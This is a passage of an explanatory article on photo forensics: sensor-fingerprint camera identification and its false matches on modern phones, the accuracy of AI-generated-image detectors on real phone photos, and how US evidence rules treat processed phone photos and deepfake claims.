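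K = Σ(R · D) / Σ(D²)

where the sums run over the reference pictures. Suppose a pixel has smoothed values of 50, 100 and 200 in three pictures, with residuals of 2, −1 and 3. The top of the fraction is 100 − 100 + 600 = 600 and the bottom is 52,500, so K is about 0.011. The pixel seems to read 1.1 per cent too high, although one of the three pictures suggested the opposite. Examiners typically use 20 or more pictures.

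To test a questioned photo, the examiner multiplies it by K, which gives the pattern that the suspect's sensor would have left in it. The next step is to measure the correlation C between that pattern and the photo's own noise residual. Software then slides one across the other and measures the correlation at every other offset, where a true fingerprint match should vanish. The score is the signed peak-to-correlation energy:

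sPCE = sign(C₀) · C₀² / (mean of C² at the other offsets)

C₀ is the correlation with the two patterns aligned, and the mean excludes a small square of offsets around that position. For an unrelated photo, alignment should make no difference, so the score should be close to zero or 1. The conventional threshold is 60, which requires an aligned correlation about 7.7 (√60) times as strong as the typical misaligned one.

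That threshold is based on *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification* (Goljan, Fridrich and Filler, 2009), which used more than a million Flickr pictures taken with 6,896 cameras of 150 models. The test recognised 97.6 per cent of true matches. Its false positive rate, the share of cameras wrongly matched to a picture they had not taken, was below 1 in 40,000. These results made the method the gold standard of the field, but *Source Camera Identification* (Klier and Baier, 2024) reviewed 100 papers and found that the image datasets supporting it were obsolete. The newest iPhone in any published dataset was the XS Max, from 2018.

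### Patterns that many phones share

The method assumes that any pattern recurring in a phone's pictures comes from its sensor. But the examiner usually works from finished photos, which the phone's software has already merged from several frames, denoised and sharpened. If that software leaves the same faint pattern in the same place in every picture, the pattern becomes part of the estimated fingerprint, and every other phone running the software shares it.

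In September 2020 Amped Software warned examiners in *Is PRNU Camera Identification Still Reliable* about false matches on very recent devices, but maintained that the method's foundations were still valid. Iuliani and colleagues then measured the problem on more than 33,000 Flickr photos from 45 phone models and 25 dedicated camera models. They built a fingerprint for each owner and tested it against photos other owners had taken with the same model.

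At the threshold of 60, 12 of the 13 iPhone models had a false positive rate below 1 per cent, while the iPhone 11 Pro had a rate of 8.5 per cent. The Samsung Galaxy S10 reached 18.1 per cent at its 12-megapixel setting. Huawei's Mate 20 Pro had a rate of 27.4 per cent at 20 megapixels and zero at 40. The step that combines neighbouring pixels to make the smaller picture may be the cause. The highest rate, 99.2 per cent, came from a dedicated camera, the Fujifilm X-T30. Its photos include the camera's serial number, so the researchers could confirm that the matching pictures came from different cameras.

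Raising the threshold would not have solved this, because for the affected models a wrong match often scored higher than the median true match. The percentages for individual models are less certain, since each is based on a handful of owners. All the false matches on the iPhone 11 Pro involved three of the seven owners, so the rate could have been zero with different owners. Those three owners' photos came from places far apart, and most of the falsely matched ones had a metadata tag for portrait mode, which blurs the background.

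### Apple's artificial noise

Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Pérez-Miguélez (2025), in *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern*, explained how portrait mode causes these matches. The iPhone takes an ordinary sharp photo, estimates how far away each part of the scene is, and blurs the background. Blurring removes the natural noise, so the background would look oddly smooth next to the face. The phone therefore adds artificial noise. In the blurred areas, the finished picture is roughly

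Z = Y′ + γ · g(Y′) · P

where Y′ is the blurred picture, γ depends on the ISO setting (the camera's light sensitivity) and g on the local brightness. P is a pattern that stays fixed for a given iPhone model and iOS version. Many models share it, and on the software the researchers examined it was the same from the iPhone 13 to the iPhone 15. The blurred areas of two strangers' portraits can therefore match each other almost perfectly, while the sensor's own fingerprint survives mainly in the parts that stayed sharp.

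The remedy is to find the blocks of the picture that contain P and ignore them. An earlier method used the phone's depth map to choose which areas to leave out, and gave one mismatched portrait a score of 1.71 million. Ignoring the blocks with P cut that to 4.62. On the photos of the three iPhone 11 Pro owners, with the threshold raised to 160, the only error left was one missed match. The method also did better than the alternatives on an iPhone 12 mini and an iPhone 15, though its results were not perfect. Newer software seems to leave the noise out near edges, where the blur still weakens the fingerprint.

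The pattern is itself useful evidence. A detector for it recognised 401 of 402 portraits, raised no false alarms on 9,677 other photos, and still worked after the portraits had been sent through WhatsApp. Finding the pattern suggests that a photo came from an iPhone's portrait mode and roughly which software the phone had, but millions of phones would match. Since the researchers could extract the pattern from ordinary portraits, a forger could presumably do the same and add it to a fake.

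### Samsung's diagonals, and a fingerprint from raw files

In a second study from the same group, *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images*, Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río (2025) found a repeating diagonal pattern in photos from the Galaxy S9, S9+, S10 and S10+. The pattern appears only in the versions sold outside the United States, which have a different processor. A fingerprint made from one S10 matched most photos from all four models. It even matched photos from the phone's own telephoto camera, which has a separate sensor. On the cheaper Galaxy A53 to A56, most scores were above 10,000 for both correct and incorrect matches.

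The researchers could not establish where the diagonals come from. The diagonals also do not explain the 18.1 per cent that Iuliani and colleagues measured on the S10, because those photos came from American versions of the phone, which lack the pattern.

The S10's "PRO" mode can save a raw file, which does not contain the diagonals. The researchers built a fingerprint from raw files and tested it against ordinary photos, including some from other phones and from the telephoto camera. At the threshold of 60, it produced no false matches and recognised 94 per cent of the photos taken by its sensor. The reference pictures had to be raw, but the questioned photo could be an ordinary processed JPEG. That is encouraging for cases where nobody kept the sensor data, but the examiner needs the phone to take new reference pictures. The method cannot be used on the A5x phones, which do not save raw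 files.

The missed photos were ones the phone had merged from several frames to capture a wide range of brightness. In one merged photo from an earlier dataset, the software had shifted the noise pattern in the top left corner by 5 pixels along one axis and 3 along the other, and in the bottom left corner by 5 and −3. No single alignment fits both corners, so the score drops even when the examiner has the right phone.

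Processing can weaken a true match even without merging. In *Empirical Evaluation of PRNU Fingerprint Variation for Mismatched Imaging Pipelines*, Joshi, Korus and colleagues (2020) developed the same raw pictures from four cameras with 13 different programs, three of them neural networks. Fingerprints from different programs had an average correlation of 0.38, where 1 would mean they were identical. On large areas of a picture, conventional programs made little difference to detection. On the small patches that examiners use to look for tampering, a mismatch between programs cut the share of true matches found by 17 percentage points on average, at a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent. The neural networks weakened matches the most. A phone's software update might have a similar effect if the photo dates from before the update and the examiner makes the fingerprint after it.

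### Subtracting what the phones have in common

In October 2026 Loison and colleagues asked whether recent phones had lost their sensor fingerprints or whether examiners were comparing the fingerprints badly. They selected 1,200 photos from 30 phones, ten each from Google (Pixel 10 Pro and Pro XL), Samsung (Galaxy S25 Ultra) and Apple (iPhone 17 Pro Max). They sorted the phones into eight groups by model and software version. Within each group they kept only photos with the most common metadata and no digital zoom, so that every photo had probably gone through the same processing. For each phone, they used 20 photos to build the fingerprint and 20 for testing.

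The conventional threshold of 60 did not work on these phones, because photos routinely scored above it when compared with the wrong phone. To hold the false positive rate to 5 per cent, the researchers had to raise the threshold to between 213 and 2,652, depending on the group. At 1,527, the threshold required for the iPhone 17 Pro Max with iOS 26.1, the test recognised only 11.2 per cent of true matches.

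Their correction starts from the fact that a shared pattern raises the score of every phone in the group by a similar amount. They score the questioned photo against the suspect's phone and against the other phones in the group, then subtract the mean of the others:

ΔsPCE = s − (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

Here s is the score of the suspect's phone, and s₁ to s_K are the scores of the K other phones. The idea comes from voice recognition, where software compares a recording with a set of background speakers as well as with the suspect. The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the background scores. Loison and colleagues tried that and dropped it, probably because they had too few phones to estimate the spread well.

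The corrected score did better in every group. The table shows the share of true matches found when the threshold allows 5 per cent false positives.

| Phone and software | Phones | Ordinary score | Its threshold | Corrected score | Its threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 10 Pro XL | 4 | 52.5% | 2,051 | 77.5% | 483 |
| Pixel 10 Pro | 6 | 50.8% | 2,652 | 60.0% | 908 |
| Galaxy S25 Ultra, version ending BYLR | 5 | 30.0% | 1,117 | 44.0% | 440 |
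| Galaxy S25 Ultra, version ending CZF5 | 3 | 51.7% | 1,802 | 63.3% | 828 |
| Galaxy S25 Ultra, version ending BZBB | 2 | 47.5% | 719 | 70.0% | 68 |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.0.1 | 2 | 32.5% | 213 | 77.5% | 9 |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.1 | 4 | 11.2% | 1,527 | 93.8% | 59 |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.2 | 4 | 13.8% | 314 | 90.0% | 30 |

On the iPhones, the shared pattern had masked each phone's individual fingerprint but not erased it. The correction helped less on Samsung and Google phones, and on one version of the Galaxy S25 Ultra the corrected score still missed more than half of the true matches.

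### A worked example

Suppose the police have a photo from an iPhone 17 Pro Max running iOS 26.1 and a suspect who owns one. An examiner compares the photo with the suspect's phone and with three others of the same model and iOS version. The suspect's phone scores 1,600 and the others score 1,550, 1,530 and 1,525.

All four scores are far above 60, so the conventional rule matches the photo to all four phones. Even the stricter threshold of 1,527 matches it to three of them. The other three phones' scores average 1,535, so the suspect's corrected score is 1,600 − 1,535 = 65, which is above the threshold of 59. The same calculation gives about −2 for the phone that scored 1,550, −28 for the one that scored 1,530 and −35 for the last, so only the suspect's phone passes.

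The margin is small and depends on which phones the examiner borrowed. If the phone that scored 1,525 had scored 1,555 instead, the mean would have been 1,545, and the suspect's phone would have failed with a corrected score of 55, even though it and the photo were unchanged.

### Why the corrected score is not ready for casework

The calculation also assumes that one of the phones in the group took the photo. This was always true in the experiment, and it made wrong phones easier to reject, because the true phone's high score raised the mean that the researchers subtracted from the wrong phones' scores. If the suspect's phone in the example had taken the photo but was left out of the group, the phone that scored 1,550 would be compared only with those that scored 1,530 and 1,525, and its corrected score would rise from −2 to 22.5. That is still below 59, but it is closer to a false match.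 In a real case the police may never have seen the true phone, so the false positive rate could be higher than 5 per cent.

Even a 5 per cent false-match rate is too high for casework, as Loison and colleagues say. If 1,000 people in a city had the right model and software version, about 50 innocent phones would pass. The researchers chose that rate because they had too few phones to measure a lower one. No group had more than six, and the iOS 26.1 group allowed 240 wrong pairings, of which 12 could pass. The whole experiment had 1,920 wrong pairings, so it could not have confirmed a rate like the 1 in 40,000 reported in 2009. The 93.8 per cent detection rate is 75 photos out of 80, all from four phones, and the researchers used the same photos to set the threshold of 59.

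Klier and Baier distinguish between verifying that one camera took a photo, which has to stand up in court, and searching a set of cameras for likely sources, which only has to give investigators a lead. The corrected score is currently better suited to searching. To use it as proof, examiners would need a fixed reference group for each model and software version, made up of phones known not to be the suspect's, and a threshold tested on other phones. They would also need to know which software version the phone was running when it took the photo, and the metadata that records this is easy to change or remove. Night mode, portrait mode and zoom remain untested.

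Larger collections of phones would help. The Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence, an American research centre, has bought ten phones of each of six iPhone and Galaxy models, according to *The Impact of Multi Camera Smart Phones on Source Camera Identification*. Buying the phones avoids the uncertainty about who took each photo on Flickr, but the newest model is the iPhone 14 Pro, and every software update may require new reference pictures.

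The method's weakness gives photographers some privacy. The Pixel 10's single-use keys do not remove the sensor fingerprint from the pixels, so its photos may still be linkable. With the corrected score, Loison and colleagues matched 60 per cent of single Pixel 10 Pro photos to the right phone in a group of six. Picking out one anonymous photographer among millions would be much harder, although somebody with hundreds of pictures from each of two accounts would presumably do better.

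### Generated pictures that match a phone

An AI-generated picture can falsely match a phone's sensor fingerprint, even though no sensor recorded it. Klier and Baier's *Boon or Bane* (2026) compared AI-generated pictures with smartphone fingerprints under standard forensic procedures. The false positive rate was 61 per cent for pictures from Adobe's Firefly Image 4 and 100 per cent for pictures from ChatGPT 5. An examiner who trusted the score could have attributed an AI-generated picture to a suspect's phone. Cropping the pictures to their centre prevented the false matches, but an examiner has to know about the problem to do this.

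## Testing AI-image detectors on real phone photos

Software that detects AI-generated images can also wrongly flag a genuine phone photo. In *Deepfakes*, a position paper accepted for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Keuper and Keuper (2025) argued that researchers had barely tested for this error. They wrote that researchers train and test detectors on old, low-resolution genuine photos, and that even the newest public collections consist mostly of old, shrunken pictures. They argued that training sets need photos computed from several exposures and lenses, because phones now produce photos this way. They also argued that "real" needs a new definition if algorithms process every photo.

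The first two claims are well supported. Eight of the 15 datasets that Keuper and Keuper examined took genuine photos from ImageNet, which dates from 2009. The iPhone photos in Re-LAION-5B, a list of 5.5 billion web images, were seven or eight years old on average.

For the third claim, they ran six detectors on 1,000 of those iPhone photos from the web and on a few dozen new ones they took with an iPhone 13 mini and a 15 Pro. DCT classified 88 per cent of the web photos as genuine but only 50 per cent of the new ones. LGRAD's figure fell from 74 to 27 per cent. CNNSpot's hardly changed, and DIRE classified every photo in both sets as fake.

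Keuper and Keuper also photographed the same scenes in good and poor light, because phones do more merging and enhancing in poor light. DCT's accuracy fell from 100 to 50 per cent in poor light, but two of the other detectors did better and three were unchanged. The new photos also differed from the web photos in size and compression, and either difference can affect a detector's results. The paper describes the new photos as raw. If they were Bayer RAW files, the iPhone would have skipped the merging that the paper blames. Keuper and Keuper call the tests a proof of concept, and the results don't support much more than that.

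### A million phone photos from the web

Von Stryk and Keuper (2026) ran a much larger test in *LAION-Mobile*. Keuper had also co-written the position paper. The pair started with Re-LAION-5B and kept pictures larger than 1,024 by 1,024 pixels whose metadata named one of 36 phone makers. Removing duplicates and dead links left 1,035,208 pictures.

Because metadata can be wrong, the pictures went through three filters. One searched the captions for signs of non-photographs such as drawings, logos and maps, and flagged 69,407 pictures. Another removed pictures as tall and narrow as a screenshot, and the third removed those with no exposure settings. Together the filters removed 99,809 pictures and left 935,399. Nobody checked these one by one, and some mistakes remain, apparently including location data that put 18 of the pictures in Antarctica.

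The researchers randomly drew 10,000 pictures from this pool, balancing the sample across manufacturers. Some links no longer worked, and 9,115 pictures received scores. The researchers scored only 738 with DIRE because it is so slow.

The test covered twelve detectors, eleven published ones and a variant of one of them, in their original trained versions where available. Some detectors look for traces that image generators leave when they enlarge a picture. Others build on the features of a general image-recognition network. DIRE reconstructs the picture with a diffusion model and measures how much the two differ.

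All the phone photos counted as genuine, so they could be used to measure false alarms but not missed fakes. To test detectors on AI-generated images, von Stryk and Keuper used 10,000 pictures from NTIRE 2026, a detector competition. Of these, 6,390 were AI-generated and 3,610 were genuine.

### How a threshold turns scores into accusations

A detector gives each picture a score, and a higher score means "more likely AI". Researchers usually summarise its performance as the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen AI image scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine photo. An AUC of 1 means the scores separate AI images from genuine photos perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

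Suppose four genuine photos score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and four images from an old generator score 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Every AI image scores higher than every photo, so the AUC is 1. Four images from a newer generator score 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45. They score higher than one, two, three and four of the photos respectively, or 10 of the 16 pairs, so the AUC drops to 0.625.

Using the detector's scores to accuse anyone also requires a threshold. Von Stryk and Keuper set it where the share of genuine photos flagged equals the share of AI images missed. With the old generator, a threshold of 0.5 makes both shares zero. With the newer one, the threshold has to drop to about 0.28, and the detector then flags two of the four photos and misses two of the four AI images. The false alarm rate rises from zero to 50 per cent even though the photos and their scores haven't changed. Keeping the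 old threshold would avoid the false alarms, but the detector would catch none of the newer images.

The study set two thresholds for each detector, one using images from ProGAN, an early generator, and the other using the NTIRE pictures. It then applied both to the phone photos.

### What the detectors did

No detector had an AUC above 0.624 on the NTIRE pictures. Five did better than chance, two did no better or worse, and five did worse, tending to give genuine photos higher scores than AI-generated images. The table shows the detector with the highest AUC and the five that had looked usable at the old threshold, with false alarm rates of 11 per cent or less.

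| Detector | AUC in its own paper | AUC on NTIRE pictures | Phone photos flagged, ProGAN threshold | Phone photos flagged, NTIRE threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIGID-DINOv3 | None (new variant) | 0.624 | 97.7% | 63.3% |
| UnivFD | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.2% | 39.1% |
| CLIP-RB | 0.970 | 0.517 | 6.1% | 42.9% |
| IAPL | 1.000 | 0.505 | 2.1% | 89.3% |
| CNNDetection | 1.000 | 0.471 | 10.5% | 17.4% |
| Effort | 1.000 | 0.457 | 3.6% | 91.3% |

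The rates in the last column range from 17 to 91 per cent, but a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that a detector is reacting to phone photos in particular. If a detector can't tell AI images from photos, a threshold that balances the two kinds of error will flag about half of all genuine photos, whatever camera took them. The rates for UnivFD and CLIP-RB are therefore roughly what the method would produce with any photos. The rates for IAPL and Effort are far above half, so those two are probably reacting to something in the phone photos.

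Few people would run a detector at such a threshold. A website that could tolerate false alarms on 5 per cent of genuine photos would set it much higher, and at that setting the best of the twelve detectors caught 13.5 per cent of the AI images. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the best caught 3.8 per cent. In practice, these detectors would be more likely to miss most AI images than to flag half of all genuine phone photos.

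### Old phones and old detectors

The study was meant to test whether modern phone processing causes detector errors, but its photos are too old to settle that. The most common phone in the collection is the iPhone 6, from 2014, and only 212 pictures came from phones released in 2021 or later. If the sample of 9,115 has the same proportion, it contains two or three of them. Von Stryk and Keuper say that the effect of current processing is untested.

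The researchers could still compare older phones with each other. Using the manufacturers' descriptions, they labelled each model as having no learned processing, a light amount or a heavy amount, and compared the heavy group with the group that had none. The position paper had predicted more false alarms on heavily processed photos. Two detectors matched that prediction, four had significantly fewer false alarms, and six showed no difference. Tiny-LaDeDa's false alarm rate was 49 percentage points lower on the heavily processed photos.

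Von Stryk and Keuper suggest that newer phones remove noise that these detectors mistake for a sign of AI. The "heavy" phones date from 2018 to 2020, when the software mostly merged frames and did not yet draw texture, so the result can't be applied to phones with generative zoom. The comparison also can't separate the effect of processing from that of other changes between an iPhone 5 and an iPhone 12. Poor light, which had hurt DCT in the earlier test, made little difference to ten of the twelve detectors.

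The detectors were old too. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning team reached an AUC of 0.997 on the competition's test images, and 0.972 on versions damaged by blur, compression and similar distortions. The winners had trained on images from current generators. The ceiling of 0.624 therefore applies to published detectors that nobody has retrained, not to what is possible in 2026. But the competition took its genuine photos from large web collections, so it didn't test detectors on photos from current phones either.

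*SSAFE* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on newer phones. Its test set mixes stock photography with photos from phones as recent as the iPhone 17 Pro and the Galaxy S25. Lee, Kim and colleagues trained the same simple classifier on different datasets. Trained on one older set, it wrongly flagged 34 per cent of the genuine pictures as AI-generated, and on another, 70 per cent. Trained on 10,000 selected images, including recent high-resolution photos from the web, it wrongly flagged 1.7 per cent and still caught 94 per cent of the AI images. Since the classifier was the same each time, the training data must account for the difference.

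That supports the position paper's call for better collections of genuine photos more than its doubts about whether detection can work. It is less certain how well this holds for phones, because Lee and colleagues did not score phone and stock photos separately. They mention more than 11,000 phone photos, but the counts they list for each phone model add up to 1,093. About 900 of those are from phones released since 2021, over four times as many as LAION-Mobile has.

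A detector that catches about 94 per cent of AI-generated images and wrongly flags only 1.7 per cent of genuine photos can still flag more genuine photos than fakes. If a website checks 10,000 pictures and 100 of them are AI-generated, the detector would flag about 94 of the fakes and 168 genuine photos.

The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) reported in October that Google's AI detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Five cases are too few to give an error rate. People who post doctored pictures have a reason to deny it, but Google updated the tool in response, which suggests that at least some of the complaints were fair.

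### What makes a photo real

To count false alarms, von Stryk and Keuper had to decide which pictures were real. They count a picture as real if a camera captured a physical scene, whatever processing the phone applied, and as fake only if a generative model synthesised its content. A night photo merged from a dozen frames therefore counts as real, and a detector that flags it has raised a false alarm.

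The definition breaks down when the camera itself contains a generative model, though it is sensible for the phones in their collection and probably close to what most people mean when they ask whether a picture is AI. A Pixel 10 Pro photo at 100x zoom meets both halves of the definition, because a camera captured the scene and a model synthesised much of the content. So does the photo of a number plate with a false A shown by Masud and colleagues. If capture by a camera takes precedence, a detector that flags the plate has raised a false alarm, even though the plate is wrong and flagging it was justified. If synthesis by a model takes precedence, the result depends on how much invented detail counts as "content", which the definition doesn't specify.

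The rule also accepts some misleading pictures, such as a photo of a monitor or a Pixel group portrait of people who never stood together.

Keuper and Keuper proposed a different test, based on whether somebody altered the picture with harmful intent. The phone's automatic processing would pass, but a shopkeeper who erases a ladder from a photo before sending it to the insurer would fail. The same eraser could remove a litter bin from a holiday photo, though, and the pixels don't show why somebody used it. Keuper and Keuper concede that intent is hard to infer from an image and that they have no suggestion for deciding which enhancements leave reality unchanged. They also consider that detectors may be the wrong tool and mention signatures as an alternative.

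### Two questions instead of one

*Beyond Real or Fake* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google and the University of British Columbia, describes a system that sorts pictures into four classes: camera, retouched, tampered and synthetic. The system looks for traces of capture by a camera and, separately, checks whether the content of the scene is consistent. The researchers expect AI retouching to damage the camera traces but leave the scene consistent. Inserting or removing an object should make the scene inconsistent in one place, and a fully generated picture should have no genuine camera traces.

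The system reached an F1 score of 0.906 on 3,200 test pictures. F1 accounts for both missed and false detections, and 1 is the best possible score. Each half alone scored about 0.78, which is good evidence that the two kinds of trace carry different information.

The system did much worse on 6,000 genuine photos from a collection outside its training data. Its average squared error there was 0.394, equivalent to giving every photo a 37 per cent chance of coming from a camera. The best of the ten older detectors in the comparison had an error of 0.095, equivalent to 69 per cent. All the retouched examples came from a single dataset, so the system may have learned to detect traces specific to one tool.

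Li and colleagues say they have not validated their scheme on computational photography, and it has no class for a picture that the camera itself retouched. A night photo whose noise the phone has filtered out may have weak camera traces and an intact scene, which is the pattern the scheme assigns to AI retouching. The scheme still has an advantage over a single label because it can class a picture as retouched without implying that it is false. Li and colleagues stress that a change in processing does not establish that what a picture depicts is wrong.

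The system can also compare a doubtful picture with a trusted one of the same scene. That would suit a phone that keeps two versions, such as the Pixel with its zoom photos or an iPhone with a reference image. It gives one similarity score for camera traces, another for content, and a map of the patches in the doubtful picture that match nothing in the trusted one.

Changing one letter on a number plate would barely affect the content score, because the score covers the whole picture. Li and colleagues warn that a high score does not rule out small edits. The map might mark the changed letter, but it is made by looking for matches anywhere in the trusted picture. If the letter was changed to an A and the plate already had another A, the new one could match it and go unmarked.

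## What American evidence rules count as an original photograph

A jury in an American federal court can see a phone photo that no detector or fingerprint test has examined. The judge applies the Federal Rules of Evidence, which took effect in 1975 and which most states have imitated. The drafters had film in mind, but their definition of an original photograph fits a phone's processed file fairly well.

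### A low bar for authenticity

Under Rule 901(a), a party offering a photo must authenticate it with "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that it is what the party claims. In *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court interpreted the same wording elsewhere in the rules to mean that a judge need only decide whether a jury could reasonably find that the fact is more likely than not true. A judge who thinks a photo is only 40 per cent likely to be genuine should therefore admit it if a reasonable juror could put the chance above 50 per cent. The other side can still try to persuade the jury that the photo is fake.

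Rule 901(b) lists ways of meeting the authentication standard. The usual one for photographs is Rule 901(b)(1), testimony from a witness with knowledge. Someone who was there testifies that the picture shows the place as it looked, and doesn't need to know how many frames the phone merged.

If nobody saw the scene, as with a security camera, the party offering the image can rely on Rule 901(b)(9), which covers evidence about a process or system "showing that it produces an accurate result". The drafters gave X-rays as an example. A phone camera can qualify too, but its accuracy may depend on what the image is meant to prove. A phone that reliably records the colour of a van may not reliably record a letter on the van's number plate at 30x zoom.

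The evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried has called for abolishing Rule 901(b)(9). *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, examines his proposal using federal court opinions from 2020 to April 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel of judges and lawyers that drafts amendments to the rules, describes the threshold for authenticity as "significantly lower" than the one for the reliability of expert testimony.

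### One photo in three forms

Suppose a passer-by photographs a van driving away after it rams the gate of a post office. The phone merges eight frames into one image, saves it as a HEIC file and discards the sensor data. The passer-by sends the picture to a police officer through a messaging app, which converts it to JPEG, and a prosecutor prints the JPEG for the trial.

Rule 1002 requires an original when a party uses a photograph "to prove its content". Lawyers call this the best-evidence rule, and it does not cover every photograph used in court. If the passer-by testifies that the van was white and that the photo shows what she saw, the photo only illustrates her testimony, and the drafters explained in 1972 that the rule does not apply then. But she could not read the number plate from where she stood, so if the prosecutor uses the photo to prove the number, the photo itself is the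 evidence and Rule 1002 applies.

Under Rule 1001(d), an original of electronically stored information is any printout or "other output readable by sight" that "accurately reflects the information". The output must therefore match what the file stores. The HEIC file stores the merged picture, so a screen that displays it correctly shows the jury an original. The rule does not require the stored information to be the first data the device recorded, so the loss of the sensor data does not by itself disqualify the picture as an original.

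The same rule adds that an original of a photograph "includes the negative or a print from it". If a phone kept its sensor data, a court could treat them as a negative, and the undeveloped file behind an Apple reference image would fit that description well. The word "includes" leaves room for other originals. Even if a judge decided that the sensor data were the only original, Rule 1004 excuses a party whose originals are lost or destroyed, unless that party destroyed them in bad faith. An owner whose phone automatically deletes every burst has hardly acted in bad faith. Someone who let Apple's servers develop a negative during a dispute, then let the negative expire after 30 days, might find it harder to rebut a claim of bad faith.

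The JPEG's hash and many of its pixel values differ from the HEIC's. Rule 1001(e) defines a duplicate as a counterpart made by an electronic or similar process that "accurately reproduces the original", which does not require every bit to match. Rule 1003 makes a duplicate as admissible as the original unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or admitting the duplicate would be unfair.

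| Item | Likely status | What the defence could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| HEIC file shown on a screen | Original, under Rule 1001(d) | Whether the screen shows the file correctly |
| Print made from the HEIC | Original, under Rule 1001(d) | Whether the printer lost detail or shifted colours |
| JPEG copy | Duplicate, under Rules 1001(e) and 1003 | Whether the conversion removed something that matters |
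| Print made from the JPEG | Duplicate, if it is still accurate | The conversion and the printing |
| The eight discarded frames | At most another original, like a negative | Little, because Rule 1004 excuses an innocent loss |

Whether a copy is accurate enough depends on what it is used to prove. A 12-megapixel phone photo is typically 4,032 pixels wide. If the messaging app shrinks it to 1,600, a number plate that was 60 pixels wide becomes 24, or between three and four pixels for each of seven characters. The JPEG still accurately reproduces the white van but not the plate, so the defence would have a good argument for seeing the HEIC.

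A photo can be an original under Rule 1001(d) even if the phone invented some of its detail. If the phone's zoom model turned an R on the van's plate into an A, the HEIC file stores an A and the screen shows an A, so the output accurately reflects the stored information. The defence would first have to find out that a model had redrawn the letter, then raise the error under Rule 901(b)(9) or argue it before the jury.

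### Certificates in place of witnesses

Since 2017, two provisions have let a proponent authenticate digital evidence with a written certificate instead of live testimony. Rule 902(13) covers a record made by "an electronic process or system that produces an accurate result". A qualified person certifies the process, and the other side gets notice and a chance to object. A prosecutor might use it to authenticate the time and location that the phone stored with the photo of the van.

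A certificate for the picture itself would be harder to write. An engineer could honestly certify that the phone saves a recognisable picture of whatever is in front of it, but probably not that its zoom renders every distant letter correctly. The committee also points out in its 2017 note to Rule 902(13) that certification "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable".

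Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file and authenticated by "a process of digital identification", which usually means matching hashes. A police examiner who copies the HEIC from the passer-by's phone can certify that the copy and the file on the phone have the same hash. The examiner cannot certify this for the JPEG and the HEIC, because their hashes differ, but a matching hash could show that the prosecutor's JPEG is the one the officer received. In either case, the certificate covers only the copying, not how the phone made the picture.

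### What a Content Credential would add

If the passer-by's phone had been a Pixel 10, which signs every JPEG its camera app saves, and the signed JPEG had reached the police intact, an examiner would still have to check the signature and certify or testify to the result. Rule 902 lists 14 kinds of evidence that need no outside witness, and a cryptographic signature is not one of them.

That result would help the prosecutor argue under Rule 901(b)(9) that a camera app on a Google-approved phone made the file at about the stated time, and that nobody had changed the pixels since. With only the HEIC, an examiner can compare the file on the phone with a copy, but has no similar evidence that the file on the phone was unaltered when the police collected it.

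The Pixel's credential does not identify the individual phone, so the passer-by would have to say that the photo came from hers. She would also have to say where she stood, which gate the picture shows, and that she photographed the street rather than a screen. The credential's label would not show whether a noise filter had erased a dent in the van's door, or which letters on the plate a zoom model had redrawn.

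The forged Android photos of 2026 give the defence another way to challenge a photo, because whoever controls a phone's operating system can get a valid credential for a false picture. This argument is weak against a passer-by with no stake in the case, but it would be stronger against a claimant who owned the phone and stood to gain from the photo.

### A claim of fakery without evidence

A court may need little information about a video's digital history to admit it as evidence. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes *State v. Amyda*, a recent case in which the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a sexual abuse conviction that rested partly on a video. Police never recovered the device that recorded it and could not trace the file's history. The defendant argued that somebody with knowledge of the recording had to authenticate it, and that AI could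 have fabricated it.

The victim had been asleep during the abuse, so she could not testify that the video matched what she had seen. But she recognised her bedroom, her clothing, her own body and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. The court held that this was enough to authenticate the video under Iowa Rule 5.901, the state's counterpart to the federal rule. It also rejected the best-evidence argument, because the defence lawyer had pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anybody had manipulated this video. There was therefore no genuine question about the original that would justify excluding a copy.

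The decision applies Iowa's rules and does not bind federal courts, but the same reasoning would defeat a general complaint about phone cameras. A lawyer who argues that phones routinely invent detail has not shown that a phone invented anything in the photo before the court. The lawyer would need evidence specific to that photo, such as the zoom level, a generative AI label, or a second picture in which the letter is an R.

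### Draft Rule 901(c): two steps for deepfakes

The advisory committee has drafted Rule 901(c) for harder cases that federal judges could soon face. Under the draft, the ordinary authentication standard applies by default, and a higher one applies only to an item that the other side has given the court some reason to doubt.

A party that claims AI fabricated an item, in whole or in part, must first present evidence "sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". The proponent must convince the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic only if the challenger meets that burden. A judge who gave a photo a 40 per cent chance of being genuine would admit it today but would have to exclude it at this second step.

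According to the committee's note on the draft, testimony from a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily satisfy the judge once the challenger has shown signs of a deepfake, because a sincere witness can mistake a fake for the real thing. The rule would also apply to items certified under Rule 902, so a hash certificate would not exempt a photo from the inquiry. A prosecutor with the photo of the van might then need the phone itself, the HEIC file, a valid credential or an Apple reference image. Provenance records would matter much more under this rule than under Rule 901(a).

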